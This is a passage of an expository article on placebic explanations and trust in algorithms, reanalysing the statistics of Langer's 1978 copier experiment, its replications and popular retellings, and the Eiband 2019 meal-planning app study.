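# Placebic and uninformative explanations that increase trust in algorithms

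## What a placebic explanation is and how its effect is measured

Programs that recommend, classify or predict often display a short explanation beside their output. Suppose a meal-planning app recommends a salad and adds the line "This was calculated by the algorithm." Another app recommends the same salad and adds that it used the user's age, weight and height to estimate her daily calorie need, then picked a lunch to fit. Both lines are presented as explanations, but the user learns which data went in and what the app did with them only from the second. She learns nothing from the first, since she already knew that an app is a program.

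The line about the algorithm is a *placebic explanation*, a statement or display with the form of an explanation from which the reader learns nothing new about why someone made a request or why a system produced its output. A *genuine explanation* gives real information about the reason or about how the system reached its output. The word "placebic" comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which found that people at a library copying machine granted a small favour more often when the request ended with "because I have to make copies". *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to software, using a nutrition app much like the invented one above. Engineers add explanations so that users can trust a system for good reasons. If an empty explanation raises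 trust as much as an informative one, a rise in trust is not evidence that users understood anything. A company could also use empty explanations to soothe its customers.

Whether a sentence is empty depends on what its reader already knows. Eiband and colleagues wrote placebic sentences whose content participants could have inferred from the study's instructions, but the same sentences might inform somebody who didn't know that a program drew up the meal plan. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) instead defines a placebic explanation as a response that looks explanatory but fails to improve understanding. This definition assumes a result that an experiment should test, whereas defining emptiness by content leaves open whether the text improves understanding. The paper contrasts placebic explanations with *actionable explanations*, which give the user something usable in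 the next decision. A genuine explanation need not be actionable. For example, few people could do anything with an accurate statement that a model gave "age" a weight of 0.31.

### Four kinds of emptiness

A *circular reason* restates the request or the output in other words. "We declined your application because it did not qualify" is an example, and so is the sentence at the copying machine.

A *feature highlight*, a common way of explaining a model, marks the words or image regions that supposedly drove the model's output. It is called a heatmap when colour shows the strength of each mark. In a *random feature highlight*, the experimenter picks the words at random. The result can look exactly like a real highlight, and only a comparison with the model would reveal the difference. It lacks *fidelity*, meaning accuracy about what the model actually used. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020),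 a guide to designing such experiments, describes low fidelity as information in the style of an explanation that does not correspond to the model.

An *irrelevant citation or text* contains information, but about something else. For example, a chatbot's answer may link to a page that does not support it. Readers discover this only if they follow the link. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people scrutinise chatbot answers, cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when their support is weak. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran a placebic control on forecasts of household electricity use, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from that of having more text to read. Their readers were language models standing in for people, so the study's design is more useful than its results for understanding human psychology.

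A *bare assertion of authority* names the source but gives no reasons, as in "our AI recommends this". It can be informative if the reader knows the source's track record. Unlike the other kinds, it often repeats the authority that the output already conveys. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking of health claims, cites studies in which people trusted algorithmic recommendations that came with no explanation. If people already trust a recommendation because it comes from an algorithm, repeating the source adds little to their trust.

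### Empty, false and odd-looking explanations

A false explanation gives a wrong reason for an algorithm's answer. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 162 participants did classification tasks with an assistant that answered at random and was right half the time. An algorithm wrote a plausible justification for each of the assistant's answers. Participants who saw the justifications switched to the assistant's answer more often, and rated their trust higher, than participants who saw only the answers. But such justifications can persuade through the reasons they claim, so the result does not carry over to an explanation like "Calculated by the algorithm," which claims no reason.

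Random highlights and irrelevant texts are hard to classify as either empty or false, because a reader may take each highlighted word as a claim about the model, and most such claims will be false. They can be counted as empty because the experimenter picks their content without regard to the output beside them, so they cannot systematically support that output. Sadeghi's algorithm, by contrast, fitted every justification to its answer.

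Some accurate explanations look wrong to people. Sadeghi and colleagues recall an image classifier that recognised wolves only by the snow in the background. The explanation accurately showed this, and it rightly lowered people's trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) used an accurate text classifier, and even its high-fidelity explanations rested on statistical relations rather than causal ones. A person looking for reasons may find such explanations baffling. *Right, No Matter Why* calls an explanation *plausible* if it fits what a person expects in the context. An explanation can have fidelity but little plausibility, as in the snow example, or be plausible with no fidelity, as with the justifications for random answers.

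### Three groups and two effects

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) notes that researchers often compare people who see an explanation with people who see none. This comparison cannot separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend a placebic baseline, which gives three randomly assigned groups. The no-explanation group sees only the output, the placebic group sees the output with an empty explanation, and the genuine group sees it with an informative one.

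Two subtractions follow. The *presence effect* is the outcome with a placebic explanation minus the outcome with none. The *content effect* is the outcome with a genuine explanation minus the outcome with a placebic one. Here are three invented experiments, each with 100 people per group, where the first three columns of numbers count the people who followed a recommendation:

| Invented experiment | None | Placebic | Genuine | Presence effect | Content effect |
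| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 62 | 65 | +12 | +3 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 65 | 0 | +15 |
| C | 50 | 38 | 65 | −12 | +27 |

Without the placebic group, a researcher would report the same 15-point gain in all three cases. In A, 12 of those points come from the mere presence of a reason. In B, all 15 come from the information in the explanation. In C, an empty reason lowers trust, and the information in the genuine one makes up that loss and adds the 15 points.

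Langer and colleagues used this logic to test two competing theories. If people process what they hear, an empty reason should work no better than no reason, as in B. If they respond to the familiar pattern of a request followed by a reason, an empty reason should work as well as a real one, as it nearly does in A.

The more closely the two texts match in other respects, the better the subtraction isolates the effect of content. If the genuine explanation is also longer or more confident in tone, the measured content effect includes the influence of those differences. The measurement also applies only to the genuine explanation tested, and a badly written one will make content look unimportant. A large positive effect is not always desirable. When the system's advice is wrong, a good explanation should help people notice, so the content effect on following the advice should be negative.

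### Trust, reliance and compliance

Those subtractions can use any of three outcomes. *Self-reported trust* is how much people say they trust the system, usually on a rating scale. *Reliance* is how often their own decisions follow the system's advice. *Compliance* is doing what a person or machine asks or directs, such as giving up one's place at a copier. People may comply without believing anybody, out of politeness or because refusing is more trouble than agreeing.

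*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes two common measures of reliance. The *agreement fraction* is the share of decisions that match the advice, including those people would have made without it. The *switch fraction* is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, so the experimenter must collect a first answer before showing it. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was correct.

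Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a choice that also depends on how much the person knows, how hard the advice is to check and what alternatives are available. Students in the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said that AI systems tend to make things up and are weak at mathematics, yet relied on them heavily. The study attributes this to social barriers that keep students from asking a human expert but do not arise with a machine.

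Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a similar gap between what people did and what they said they would do. In their first experiment, undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with a chat model instructed to defend an assigned answer, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. In one condition, the model defended the wrong answer on the first four questions. On the fifth, it contradicted each participant's initial answer, and 61% switched to its answer. Yet in the exit survey, participants in that condition rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7. The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because the researchers picked a fifth question on which each participant felt unsure, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched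 by chance. Participants also gave their ratings after learning how the fifth question turned out.

In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust ratings correlated with following the AI's recommendation at 0.425, accounting for about 18% of the variation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a person's general propensity to trust did not predict reliance, and hypothesizes more narrowly that the trust people report at the end of one problem is associated with switching to the AI's answer on the next. With a correlation like the one in the fact-checking experiment, an empty explanation could raise ratings while changing few decisions. A presence effect on ratings therefore does not establish one on decisions, and each outcome needs its own pair of subtractions.

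### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If placebic explanations work as well as genuine ones, the content effect is close to zero. A non-significant difference is not enough to establish this, though researchers often cite one as support. For example, if 54 of 60 people follow the advice with a genuine explanation and 50 of 60 with a placebic one, the difference of about 7 percentage points is not significant. But its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 points in favour of the placebic explanation to 19 points in favour of the genuine one, so the data are compatible with either no content effect or a large one.

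Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Small studies make the problem worse because they are more likely to miss a real difference. Three of the five hypotheses of Shymanski and colleagues predict no significant difference, a result that a very small experiment would produce almost automatically. Lukassen and colleagues were more careful. For every null result on accuracy, they calculated the probability that the effect was negligible, meaning within roughly 5 points either way, and required 95% before claiming practical equivalence.

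An *equivalence test* presumes that the explanations differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The researcher fixes a margin *d* in advance, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. One test then tries to reject the possibility that the genuine explanation is better by *d* or more, and another that it is worse by *d* or more. The researcher can call the explanations equivalent only if both tests succeed, which amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly between −*d* and +*d*. An experiment can also show neither a difference nor equivalence, as the 60-person example does for a margin of 10 points.

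For outcomes that people either do or do not do, such as following advice, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the rate in both groups. With *n* people per group, the difference between two observed rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). The margin must exceed this error by a factor of 1.645 for each test to work at the 5% level. The additional 1.282 gives an 80% chance that both tests succeed when the true rates are equal: it allows a 10% risk of failure at each end. Setting *d* equal to 2.927 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the formula, which agrees with the one behind Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a set of online tools for planning clinical trials. A worked example from UC Davis Health, with a rate of 85% and a margin of 10 points, comes to 219 people per group, and so does the formula.

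With rates near 90% and a margin of 10 points, the required sample is about 155 people per group. With rates near 50% it is about 430, because yes-or-no outcomes vary most when both are equally likely. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples both numbers. The test is also less informative at 90%, because a genuine explanation could raise the rate by at most 10 points, which is no more than the margin.

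These are minimum figures because they assume the true difference is exactly zero. Penn State's *Sample Size and Power*, a page of course notes on clinical trials, calls that assumption optimistic. If the genuine explanation is 3 points better, only 7 points of the margin remain, and the requirement rises to about 230 people per group at 90% and about 630 at 50%.

The same calculation applies to ratings, with the margin measured in standard deviations. According to Lakens, a study needs 70 people per group for a margin of half a standard deviation and 429 for a fifth of one. Shymanski and colleagues had 63 people in each group, which gave them a good chance of showing that two sets of ratings are equal to within about half a standard deviation, but no closer.

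## The copying-machine experiment of 1978 and the attempts to repeat it

The experiment that the word "placebic" comes from had 15 to 25 people in each group, roughly a tenth of what an equivalence test with a 10-point margin would need. Psychologists, economists and business writers have nevertheless cited it for decades as evidence that an empty reason works as well as a good one. Langer and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* with two further experiments on letters and memos. At the copier they measured only compliance, not trust in the stranger, and no program gave advice, so the experiment bears on trust in algorithms only by analogy.

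### A stranger at the copier

The experimenter sat at a library table at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, within sight of a copying machine. When someone put papers on the machine, the experimenter walked over just before the person paid and asked to go first. Every request began with the number of pages the experimenter had, as in "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" A third of the people heard only that. For another third the experimenter added "because I have to make copies", and for the rest "because I'm in a rush". The clause about copies is placebic, while the clause about the rush gives a reason, though a thin one, why waiting would be a problem.

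The experimenters approached 120 people, 68 men and 52 women, who were about to use the copying machine. They approached nobody when there was a line, and they left at least five minutes between one person and the next. Each encounter involved only the person at the machine and the stranger who wanted to use it, although many retellings have the stranger cutting a queue.

Langer and colleagues also compared small favours with big ones. The experimenter asked to copy either 5 or 20 pages, then went back to the table and counted the copies the other person made. The favour counted as small if that person had more pages than the experimenter, and big if they had fewer. For example, someone with 30 pages who let the experimenter copy 20 was doing a small favour, while someone with 3 pages who let the experimenter copy 5 was doing a big one.

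This was a sensible way to measure the burden of waiting, but although the researchers assigned the wordings at random, the size of the favour depended partly on how much each person had brought to copy. People with long jobs therefore ended up in the small-favour groups more often. The linguist Mark Liberman pointed out in *Generalization and truth* (Language Log, 2009) that the people at the copier were presumably a mixture of students, faculty and secretaries, who could have differed in job length, time pressure and copying habits. This does not bias a comparison between two wordings within the small-favour groups, but a difference between small and big favours may partly be a difference between kinds of people. The experimenter also classified each favour after hearing the answer.

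A woman who did not know the hypotheses ran half of the sessions, and a man who knew them ran the others. An experimenter who expects "because I have to make copies" to work may unintentionally say it more warmly or look more hopeful. The woman got more agreement than the man (p < 0.01). Langer and colleagues found no sign that this difference depended on the wording or the size of the favour, so they combined the two experimenters' results. But with only about ten people for each combination of experimenter, wording and favour size, their analysis could easily have missed such a dependence.

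### The script theory

Langer and colleagues wanted to know how often people seem to have thought about what they are doing when they have not. They borrowed the idea of a *script* from the psychologist Robert Abelson, who meant by it the sequence of events a person expects in a familiar situation. People who have heard many requests have learned that a favour usually comes with a reason and that one usually says yes. Langer and colleagues wrote this script as "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply". In their theory, a listener complies with a request that fits this pattern without checking what Y is.

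They called such behaviour *mindless*, meaning that a listener skips the reason because it resembles so many earlier ones that its content seems already known. Langer and Abelson had found something similar in 1972 when they reordered the words of a request for help. The opening words affected how many people complied. Abelson's scripts left room for thought, though, and according to a note at the end of the 1978 article, "script" there means mindlessness.

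An unfamiliar sentence structure should break the script, and so should a favour that takes real effort, because the listener then has a motive to attend to what the other person means. The theory therefore predicts that the placebic reason will work as well as the genuine one only when the favour is small. When the favour is big, people should listen, and "I have to make copies" gives them no information, so the placebic reason should do no better than the bare request, while the genuine reason should help.

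The results followed this pattern closely. The article gives proportions and group sizes, from which the counts follow:

| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Genuine reason | Presence effect | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) | +33 points | 0 |
| Big | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) | 0 | +18 points |
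| Both together | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 50% (20 of 40) | 62.5% (25 of 40) | +12.5 points | +12.5 points |

The size of the favour mattered far more than the wording. Across the three wordings, 83% of people granted a small favour and 30% granted a big one.

### How much the numbers can support

Langer and colleagues rested their case on planned contrasts, which are comparisons that researchers choose in advance based on a theory. For small favours, they combined the placebic and genuine groups and compared them with the people who heard the bare request, which gave F(1, 114) = 6.35 (p ≈ 0.013). F compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them, and readers can reproduce this value from the table. But the contrast mixes people who heard an empty reason with people who heard a good one. The surprising claim is that an empty reason helps, and the relevant figures are the 14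 of 15 people who agreed in the placebic group and the 9 of 15 who agreed after the bare request.

Applying the planned contrast's method to those two groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.03. That method treats yes-or-no answers as measurements on a continuous scale, which is a rough approximation when the groups are this small and nearly everyone in one of them agrees. Fisher's exact test doesn't need this approximation, and it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Seven of the 30 people refused. If the wording made no difference, randomly splitting the 30 into two groups of 15 would put at least six of the seven refusals in the same group about 8% of the time.

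If one more person in the placebic group had refused, the exact p-value would have been 0.21. With 9 of 15 people agreeing to the bare request, the exact test would have fallen below 5% only if all 15 people in the placebic group had agreed. An experiment this small can reach significance only when the observed difference is very large, so significant differences tend to overstate the true one. The data are compatible with a presence effect between almost zero and about 60 percentage points. If the true effect were half the observed one, a researcher would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

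The finding that the empty reason did as well as the good one is no firmer. With the empty reason, 14 of 15 people agreed, compared with 15 of 16 with the good one. The 90% confidence interval for the difference extends about 15 percentage points either way, which is too wide to establish equivalence within 10 points. Agreement was also so close to 100% that the good reason had almost no room to do better.

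Langer and colleagues claimed that empty reasons work for small favours but fail for big ones. An empty reason raised compliance by 33 percentage points for small favours and 0 for big ones, so the claim depends on the difference between these two effects. The standard error of that difference is about 19 points, which puts it less than two standard errors from zero. A broader test of whether the effect of wording changed with the size of the favour, calculated from the table, gives a p-value of about 0.24. The article reports effects of wording, favour size and experimenter, but no interaction between wording and favour size.

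The two identical figures of 24% for big favours also don't rule out a sizeable effect of an empty reason, helpful or harmful, because with 25 people in each group the 95% interval around the zero difference runs about 24 points either way. For big favours, comparing the genuine reason with the other two groups gave F(1, 114) = 2.83 and a p-value of about 0.095, which Langer and colleagues described as a tendency.

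The article also makes a small error in reporting the overall effect of wording across all 120 people. It gives F(2, 108) = 3.02 with p < 0.05, but that F-value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053. The difference between 0.049 and 0.053 is unimportant, but the error shows how close the results were to the 0.05 threshold for significance.

Combining small and big favours gives 40 people for each wording. The empty reason then raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The genuine reason added another 12.5 points. The combined rates are not a fair test of the script theory, which predicted different results for the two kinds of favour, and they depend on how many people happened to bring long jobs to the library that week. But a reader of business advice probably wants to know whether adding any "because" to a request helps in general, and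 the combined rates suggest that it might.

The experiment is weak evidence for the script theory, which these calculations do not disprove. The predictions came before the results and the pattern fits them well, but the experiment needed to be repeated with more participants.

### A pointless questionnaire and a memo that asked for itself

The other two experiments in the article tested the same theory on written messages. In Experiment 2, Langer and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to 40 people picked at random from the Manhattan telephone directory and to 40 physicians from the Yellow Pages. It contained five meaningless questions, such as whether forests or playgrounds are more enjoyable places to spend time. The cover letter had no letterhead. It either requested or demanded the questionnaire's return and was either signed or unsigned.

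The researchers assumed that people are used to signed requests and unsigned demands, and that a letter in one of these familiar forms would trigger the habit of replying. The physicians behaved roughly as predicted, returning 55% of the familiar-looking letters and 32% of the others. The people from the general directory did the opposite, returning 20% of the familiar-looking letters and 37% of the others. The researchers had expected the form of the letter to make no difference to this group, who presumably had less experience with formal mail. They then suggested that office workers are used to receiving signed demands and unsigned requests from their employers. That may be true, but they came up with this explanation to fit a result they already had.

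For Experiment 3 they therefore worked out the script before testing it. They collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 secretaries at the Graduate Center and found that 68% were unsigned requests. Then they sent 40 secretaries a memo that said only to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who got it as an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who got it in one of the other three forms. The article reports this difference as t(38) = 1.78 with p < 0.05, which is correct for a one-sided test, but the two-sided p-value is about 0.08.

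These experiments are less relevant to empty explanations than the copier study is, because neither message gave a reason. The high rate of return is also easy to explain, since putting a sheet of paper in the internal mail takes a few seconds and finding out why somebody wants it takes longer. A secretary who had thought about it might well have sent it back. Langer and colleagues partly conceded this, writing that participants may have been thinking about something other than what researchers consider relevant. They said the stronger claim, that participants' minds were relatively blank, would have to remain conjecture until someone devised a better method.

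### Folkes and the reasons that people heard

If people follow a script when they hear "because", a bad reason should work as well as a good one, as long as the favour is small. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tested this by varying how much control the speaker had over the reason. Someone who says "because I feel really sick" cannot help being sick, whereas someone who says "because I don't want to wait" could choose to wait.

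In Folkes's first study, 82 people at copying machines complied less when the speaker's reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling sick. In the second and third studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons within the speaker's control got less compliance than the requests from 1978, and neither study reproduced the 1978 result. In the fourth study, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions intended to make them think harder about the requests, and their pattern of compliance suggested that they processed the requests in depth. She concluded that people in such situations do attend to what the other person says.

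The first three studies are a problem for the script theory. "Because I don't want to wait" has the same structure as "because I have to make copies", and according to the 1978 article, that structure triggers the script. If so, a rude reason should have worked as well as an empty one whenever the favour was small.

The later studies are a weaker test of the placebic effect itself. "I don't want to wait" is not an empty reason, because it tells the listener that the speaker is impatient. People might notice that a reason is selfish but still fail to notice that a reason is redundant. The failures to replicate are also less decisive than they seem. The second study divided 42 people among several wordings, so its groups were as small as those of 1978. The third study, with 96 people, has more weight, though its groups were still small.

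Langer and her co-authors replied in the same journal in 1985. They wrote that Folkes's results did not change their position that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", and that the larger task was to specify when mindlessness is likely. This is consistent with the 1978 article, which limited the effect to familiar messages and small efforts. But if people who respond to content count as mindful and people who ignore it count as mindless, any result fits unless the theory predicts beforehand which behaviour to expect. The 1978 article did make such predictions. To reconcile Folkes's results with them, one would have to argue that the favours in her studies were too big, or that "I don't want to wait" is odd enough to make people start listening.

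### Later repetitions

Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) give the best summary of later work in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, a trial of whether giving a reason would persuade Finnish students to wear a motion sensor. They distinguish a naïve version of the "because-heuristic", in which reasons increase compliance, from a weak version, in which reasons do so only when the favour seems small. The weak version is closer to what Langer and colleagues claimed.

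They converted the earlier results to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, a *d* of 0.2 is a difference of about 10 percentage points. The table lists their figures, along with the result of their own trial:

| Study | Comparison | *d* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Langer and colleagues | Reason against none, small favours | 0.87 |
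| Langer and colleagues | Reason against none, big favours | 0.13 |
| *Mindlessness or mindfulness* | All reasons together against none | −0.03 |
| Key, Edlund and colleagues, a direct replication | Placebic reason against none | 0.67 |
| Key, Edlund and colleagues, a direct replication | Genuine reason against none | 0.69 |
| A conceptual replication | Reason against none, small requests | 0.22 or 0.43 |
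| Another conceptual replication | Reason against none, small requests | 0.15 |
| Another conceptual replication | Reason against none, large requests | 0.21 |
| Heino and colleagues | Text message with a reason against one without | No difference, effects beyond about ±0.3 ruled out |

The study by Key and colleagues is the best evidence for the 1978 result, and the only published direct replication of the copier experiment that Heino and colleagues knew of. An empty reason raised compliance substantially, and almost exactly as much as a genuine one. One weakness is that the researchers excluded 34 of their 163 participants, about a fifth. Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if nobody is excluded or the exclusions are unrelated to what people heard and how they answered. Even if the exclusions were harmless, the remaining sample of 129 is small. If those people were split evenly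 among the three wordings, the 95% interval around the placebic effect of 0.67 would run from about 0.2 to 1.1.

The near-zero value for Folkes also needs careful interpretation because it averages over all of her reasons, including the ones that people disliked. If a sympathetic reason raises compliance and a selfish one lowers it, the average can be zero even though people responded to both.

The two conceptual replications, which tested the same idea with different procedures, found small effects. The larger figure for the first includes an additional persuasion group, which the smaller figure leaves out. In the second, reasons helped slightly more with requests people saw as large (0.21) than with those they saw as small (0.15). The script theory predicts the opposite, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

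The trial by Heino and colleagues used text messages. Of 375 vocational students with an average age of 18 who had agreed to wear a motion sensor on the waist for a week, 280 accepted a daily reminder. The researchers randomly assigned these 280 to one of two sets of messages. One set contained only a greeting, the reminder and thanks. The other began the reminder with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Students who received reasons wore the sensor for a median total of 4,808 minutes (about 80 hours), compared with 4,909 minutes for those who received plain reminders. The difference was not significant, and an equivalence test rejected effects larger than about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction.

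The equivalence test makes this a stronger null result than Folkes's. The researchers had planned to try a new message in a second wave of students, but they reused both sets of messages after the first wave showed no difference between them. Collecting more data after seeing the results makes false positives more likely, but that matters little here because no positive result appeared.

The trial differs from the copier experiment in ways that could explain the result. Its reasons were flattering and mildly informative, whereas "I have to make copies" gives no information. The students had already agreed to wear the sensor, so the messages only reminded them of that decision. Some students may not have read the messages, and the researchers had no log of which ones were opened. Heino and colleagues suggest that the heuristic might work only face to face, and only before people have committed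 themselves.

Other research makes it plausible that the effect is limited to face-to-face requests. In a study described by the online publication Silicon Canals, Vanessa Bohns and M. Mahdi Roghanizad had 490 people ask 1,490 others to proofread half a page of text. People agreed more often to requests made in person than to those made through any medium, and more often to voice or video requests than to text. The study did not vary the reasons people gave, but it suggests that someone waiting beside a copier for an answer exerts a pressure that a line of text, the form most software explanations take, does not.

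These studies make it likely that an empty reason can help a small request made in person succeed, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well. The 1978 experiment and its direct replication both found a large effect, while most of the later, looser tests found a small one or none. No study in the table is large enough to show that an empty reason works as well as a good one.

### What the retellings left out

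The best-known misreport is by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who presented a difference between rates as a rule about what people do. In a 2003 article based on his Nobel lecture, he wrote that people at the copier rejected bare requests, and that "almost any statement that had the general form of an explanation was accepted". Language Log compared this description with the experiment's table of results. People granted 60% of the bare requests for a small favour and 37.5% of all bare requests. They refused half of the placebic requests overall and 76% of those for a big favour.

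A reader of that post defended Kahneman, arguing that he was discussing situations in which people do not monitor their own thinking closely, so only the small-favour results were relevant, and that a review article has to simplify. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out the big favours, but not of the statement about bare requests, because most people granted those when the favour was small.

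Business and self-help writers have gone further. James Clear lists the results as 60%, 94% and 93%, which are the small-favour figures, and writes that Langer's work "proved" that people will act on a reason even if it makes no sense. Heino and colleagues quote a book by the persuasion researcher Robert Cialdini and two co-authors on the "unique motivational influence of the word *because*". In 2024 CNBC said in a headline that a Harvard study showed how using one word more often could make readers "50% more influential". That figure matches the relative gain of a little over half for small favours, where agreement rose from 60% to 93% or 94%. Across all the favours, the empty reason raised agreement by a third, and for big favours it did not raise agreement. Langer worked at Harvard, but the experiment took place at the City University of New York, where her two co-authors worked.

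Careful writers also misreport the experiment. Heino and colleagues say that the small favour was five pages and the big one ten. The experimenters asked to copy 5 or 20 pages, and either number could be a small or a big favour depending on how many pages the other person had to copy. A replication that defined small and big favours by fixed page counts would test something slightly different.

Some popular accounts do better. Irrational Labs, a behavioural science firm, quotes only the 93% and the 60%, but presents them as a result about small actions. It also questions the sample size and describes the Finnish trial that found no effect. Silicon Canals gives all six percentages, reports that the effect of the genuine reason on big favours fell short of conventional statistical significance, and warns that two identical percentages in a sample do not prove that an effect is exactly zero.

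## Empty reasons in a nutrition app and a school mathematics platform

Weller (2017), in a short workshop paper titled *Challenges for Transparency*, applied the findings of the copier experiment to algorithms. He listed eight purposes of explanations. Developers use them to find faults, regulators use them to trace what went wrong, and people who were refused credit use them to challenge the decision. Explanations for six of the purposes broadly benefit society, provided they are accurate. Explanations for the other two benefit the company that runs the system instead of the reader. The company explains a decision so that customers feel comfortable and keep using the product, or explains a recommendation so that they click and buy.

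The copier figures led Weller to worry that such a company might use "an empty explanation as a psychological tool to soothe users". Weller quoted only the rates for small favours, so the warning rested on 46 people in a library, none of whom was taking advice from a machine. Two years later Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on software, in what they believed to be the first user study to do so.

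### Lunch for a mother who dislikes salad

The researchers invited 30 people to their laboratory, randomly assigned ten to each of the three groups, and gave everyone a phone with a mock meal-planning app. The participants were German, between 22 and 43 years old, and all had an IT background. They chose an application in which a bad recommendation does little harm, to match the small favour at the copier.

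Each participant planned meals for an imaginary mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kg in three months. Planning for someone else kept the participants' own tastes out of the results. The mother liked salad least and wanted to eat something else "as long as it does not affect the result too much". The app asked for her details, then showed a recommendation and two alternatives for each meal. For lunch it always recommended a salad.

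The placebic and genuine groups saw explanations at four points, here translated from German and partly paraphrased:

| Point in the app | Placebic group | Genuine group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for personal details | The details "are necessary for the algorithm" | The algorithm works out calorie and nutrient needs and builds a plan from them |
| Asking for age, weight and height | The algorithm "takes them into account" | The algorithm uses them to calculate figures such as minimum calorie intake and body mass index, which go into the plan |
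| Asking for the diet goal | The algorithm can then "adjust your plan accordingly" | The algorithm can then take the goal into account for the plan and its nutritional values |
| Recommending a meal | The user will "reach the best result" with the recommendation, since the algorithm calculated it | The user will "reach the best result" with the recommendation, since the algorithm calculated calories and nutrients from her details |

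The genuine group also saw how certain the system was about a recommendation. The researchers had fixed the recommendations for both versions in advance, using no algorithm, so even the genuine explanations described calculations that never took place. They count as genuine because a user who believed them would have learned how the app supposedly worked. The two versions could also have differed more. Their sentences about the diet goal are nearly the same, and people with an IT background could probably have guessed that a diet app calculates calories.

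After choosing the meals, participants told the researchers why they had chosen them and then filled in a questionnaire. The table gives the number of people, out of ten in each group, who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement about trust or understanding:

| Statement | None | Placebic | Genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| The information is believable | 6 | 9 | 10 |
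| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| The algorithm helps me achieve my goals | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| I feel I have understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| The explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| The scope and content of the explanations were right | 1 | 8 | 8 |

On the first five statements, which concern trust, the no-explanation group agreed 18 times out of a possible 50, the placebic group 42 times and the genuine group 46. Eiband and colleagues reported these results descriptively because the groups were so small, and wrote only of a "tendency". As a rough test of their counts for the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", Fisher's exact test on 2 of 10 against 9 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.005, which stays just under 0.05 after correcting for the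 choice among eight statements. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the presence effect on ratings.

The procedure may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. The last two statements concern explanations that the no-explanation group never saw, so its low scores there mean little. Everyone in that group had also just told a researcher why they had turned down the lunch the app recommended, as described below, and defending that choice may have led them to rate the app lower.

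The evidence that the empty explanation worked as well as the genuine one is much weaker. Six of the ten people in the genuine group *strongly* agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three of the ten in the placebic group. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37), but with groups this small, an equivalence test would need a margin of about 1.3 standard deviations, so it could treat the two explanations as equivalent even if their effects differed greatly.

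The lunch choices measure reliance. Nobody in the no-explanation group chose the salad, and all ten gave the mother's dislike of it as their reason. Four of the ten people in the placebic group chose it, as did four of the ten in the genuine group. Fisher's exact test comparing the no-explanation and placebic groups gives a two-sided p-value of 0.087, close to the 0.08 for small favours at the copier. Combining the two groups that saw explanations, as Langer and colleagues did, lowers the p-value to about 0.03 but does not isolate the effect of the empty explanations. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the placebic and genuine groups extends almost 40 percentage points either side of zero.

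People also reported trusting the algorithm more often than they followed it. Nine people in the placebic group and all ten in the genuine group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, but six people in each group did not choose the salad it recommended.

### What the placebo told people about the salad

The fourth placebic sentence is a problem for the lunch result because it gave participants information relevant to the choice. The mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would set back her weight loss too much, so to choose sensibly, participants needed to know whether the salad would help her lose more weight than the alternatives. The no-explanation group could see that the app recommended the salad, but not how much eating something else would set her back. The placebic group read that she would reach the best result with the salad.

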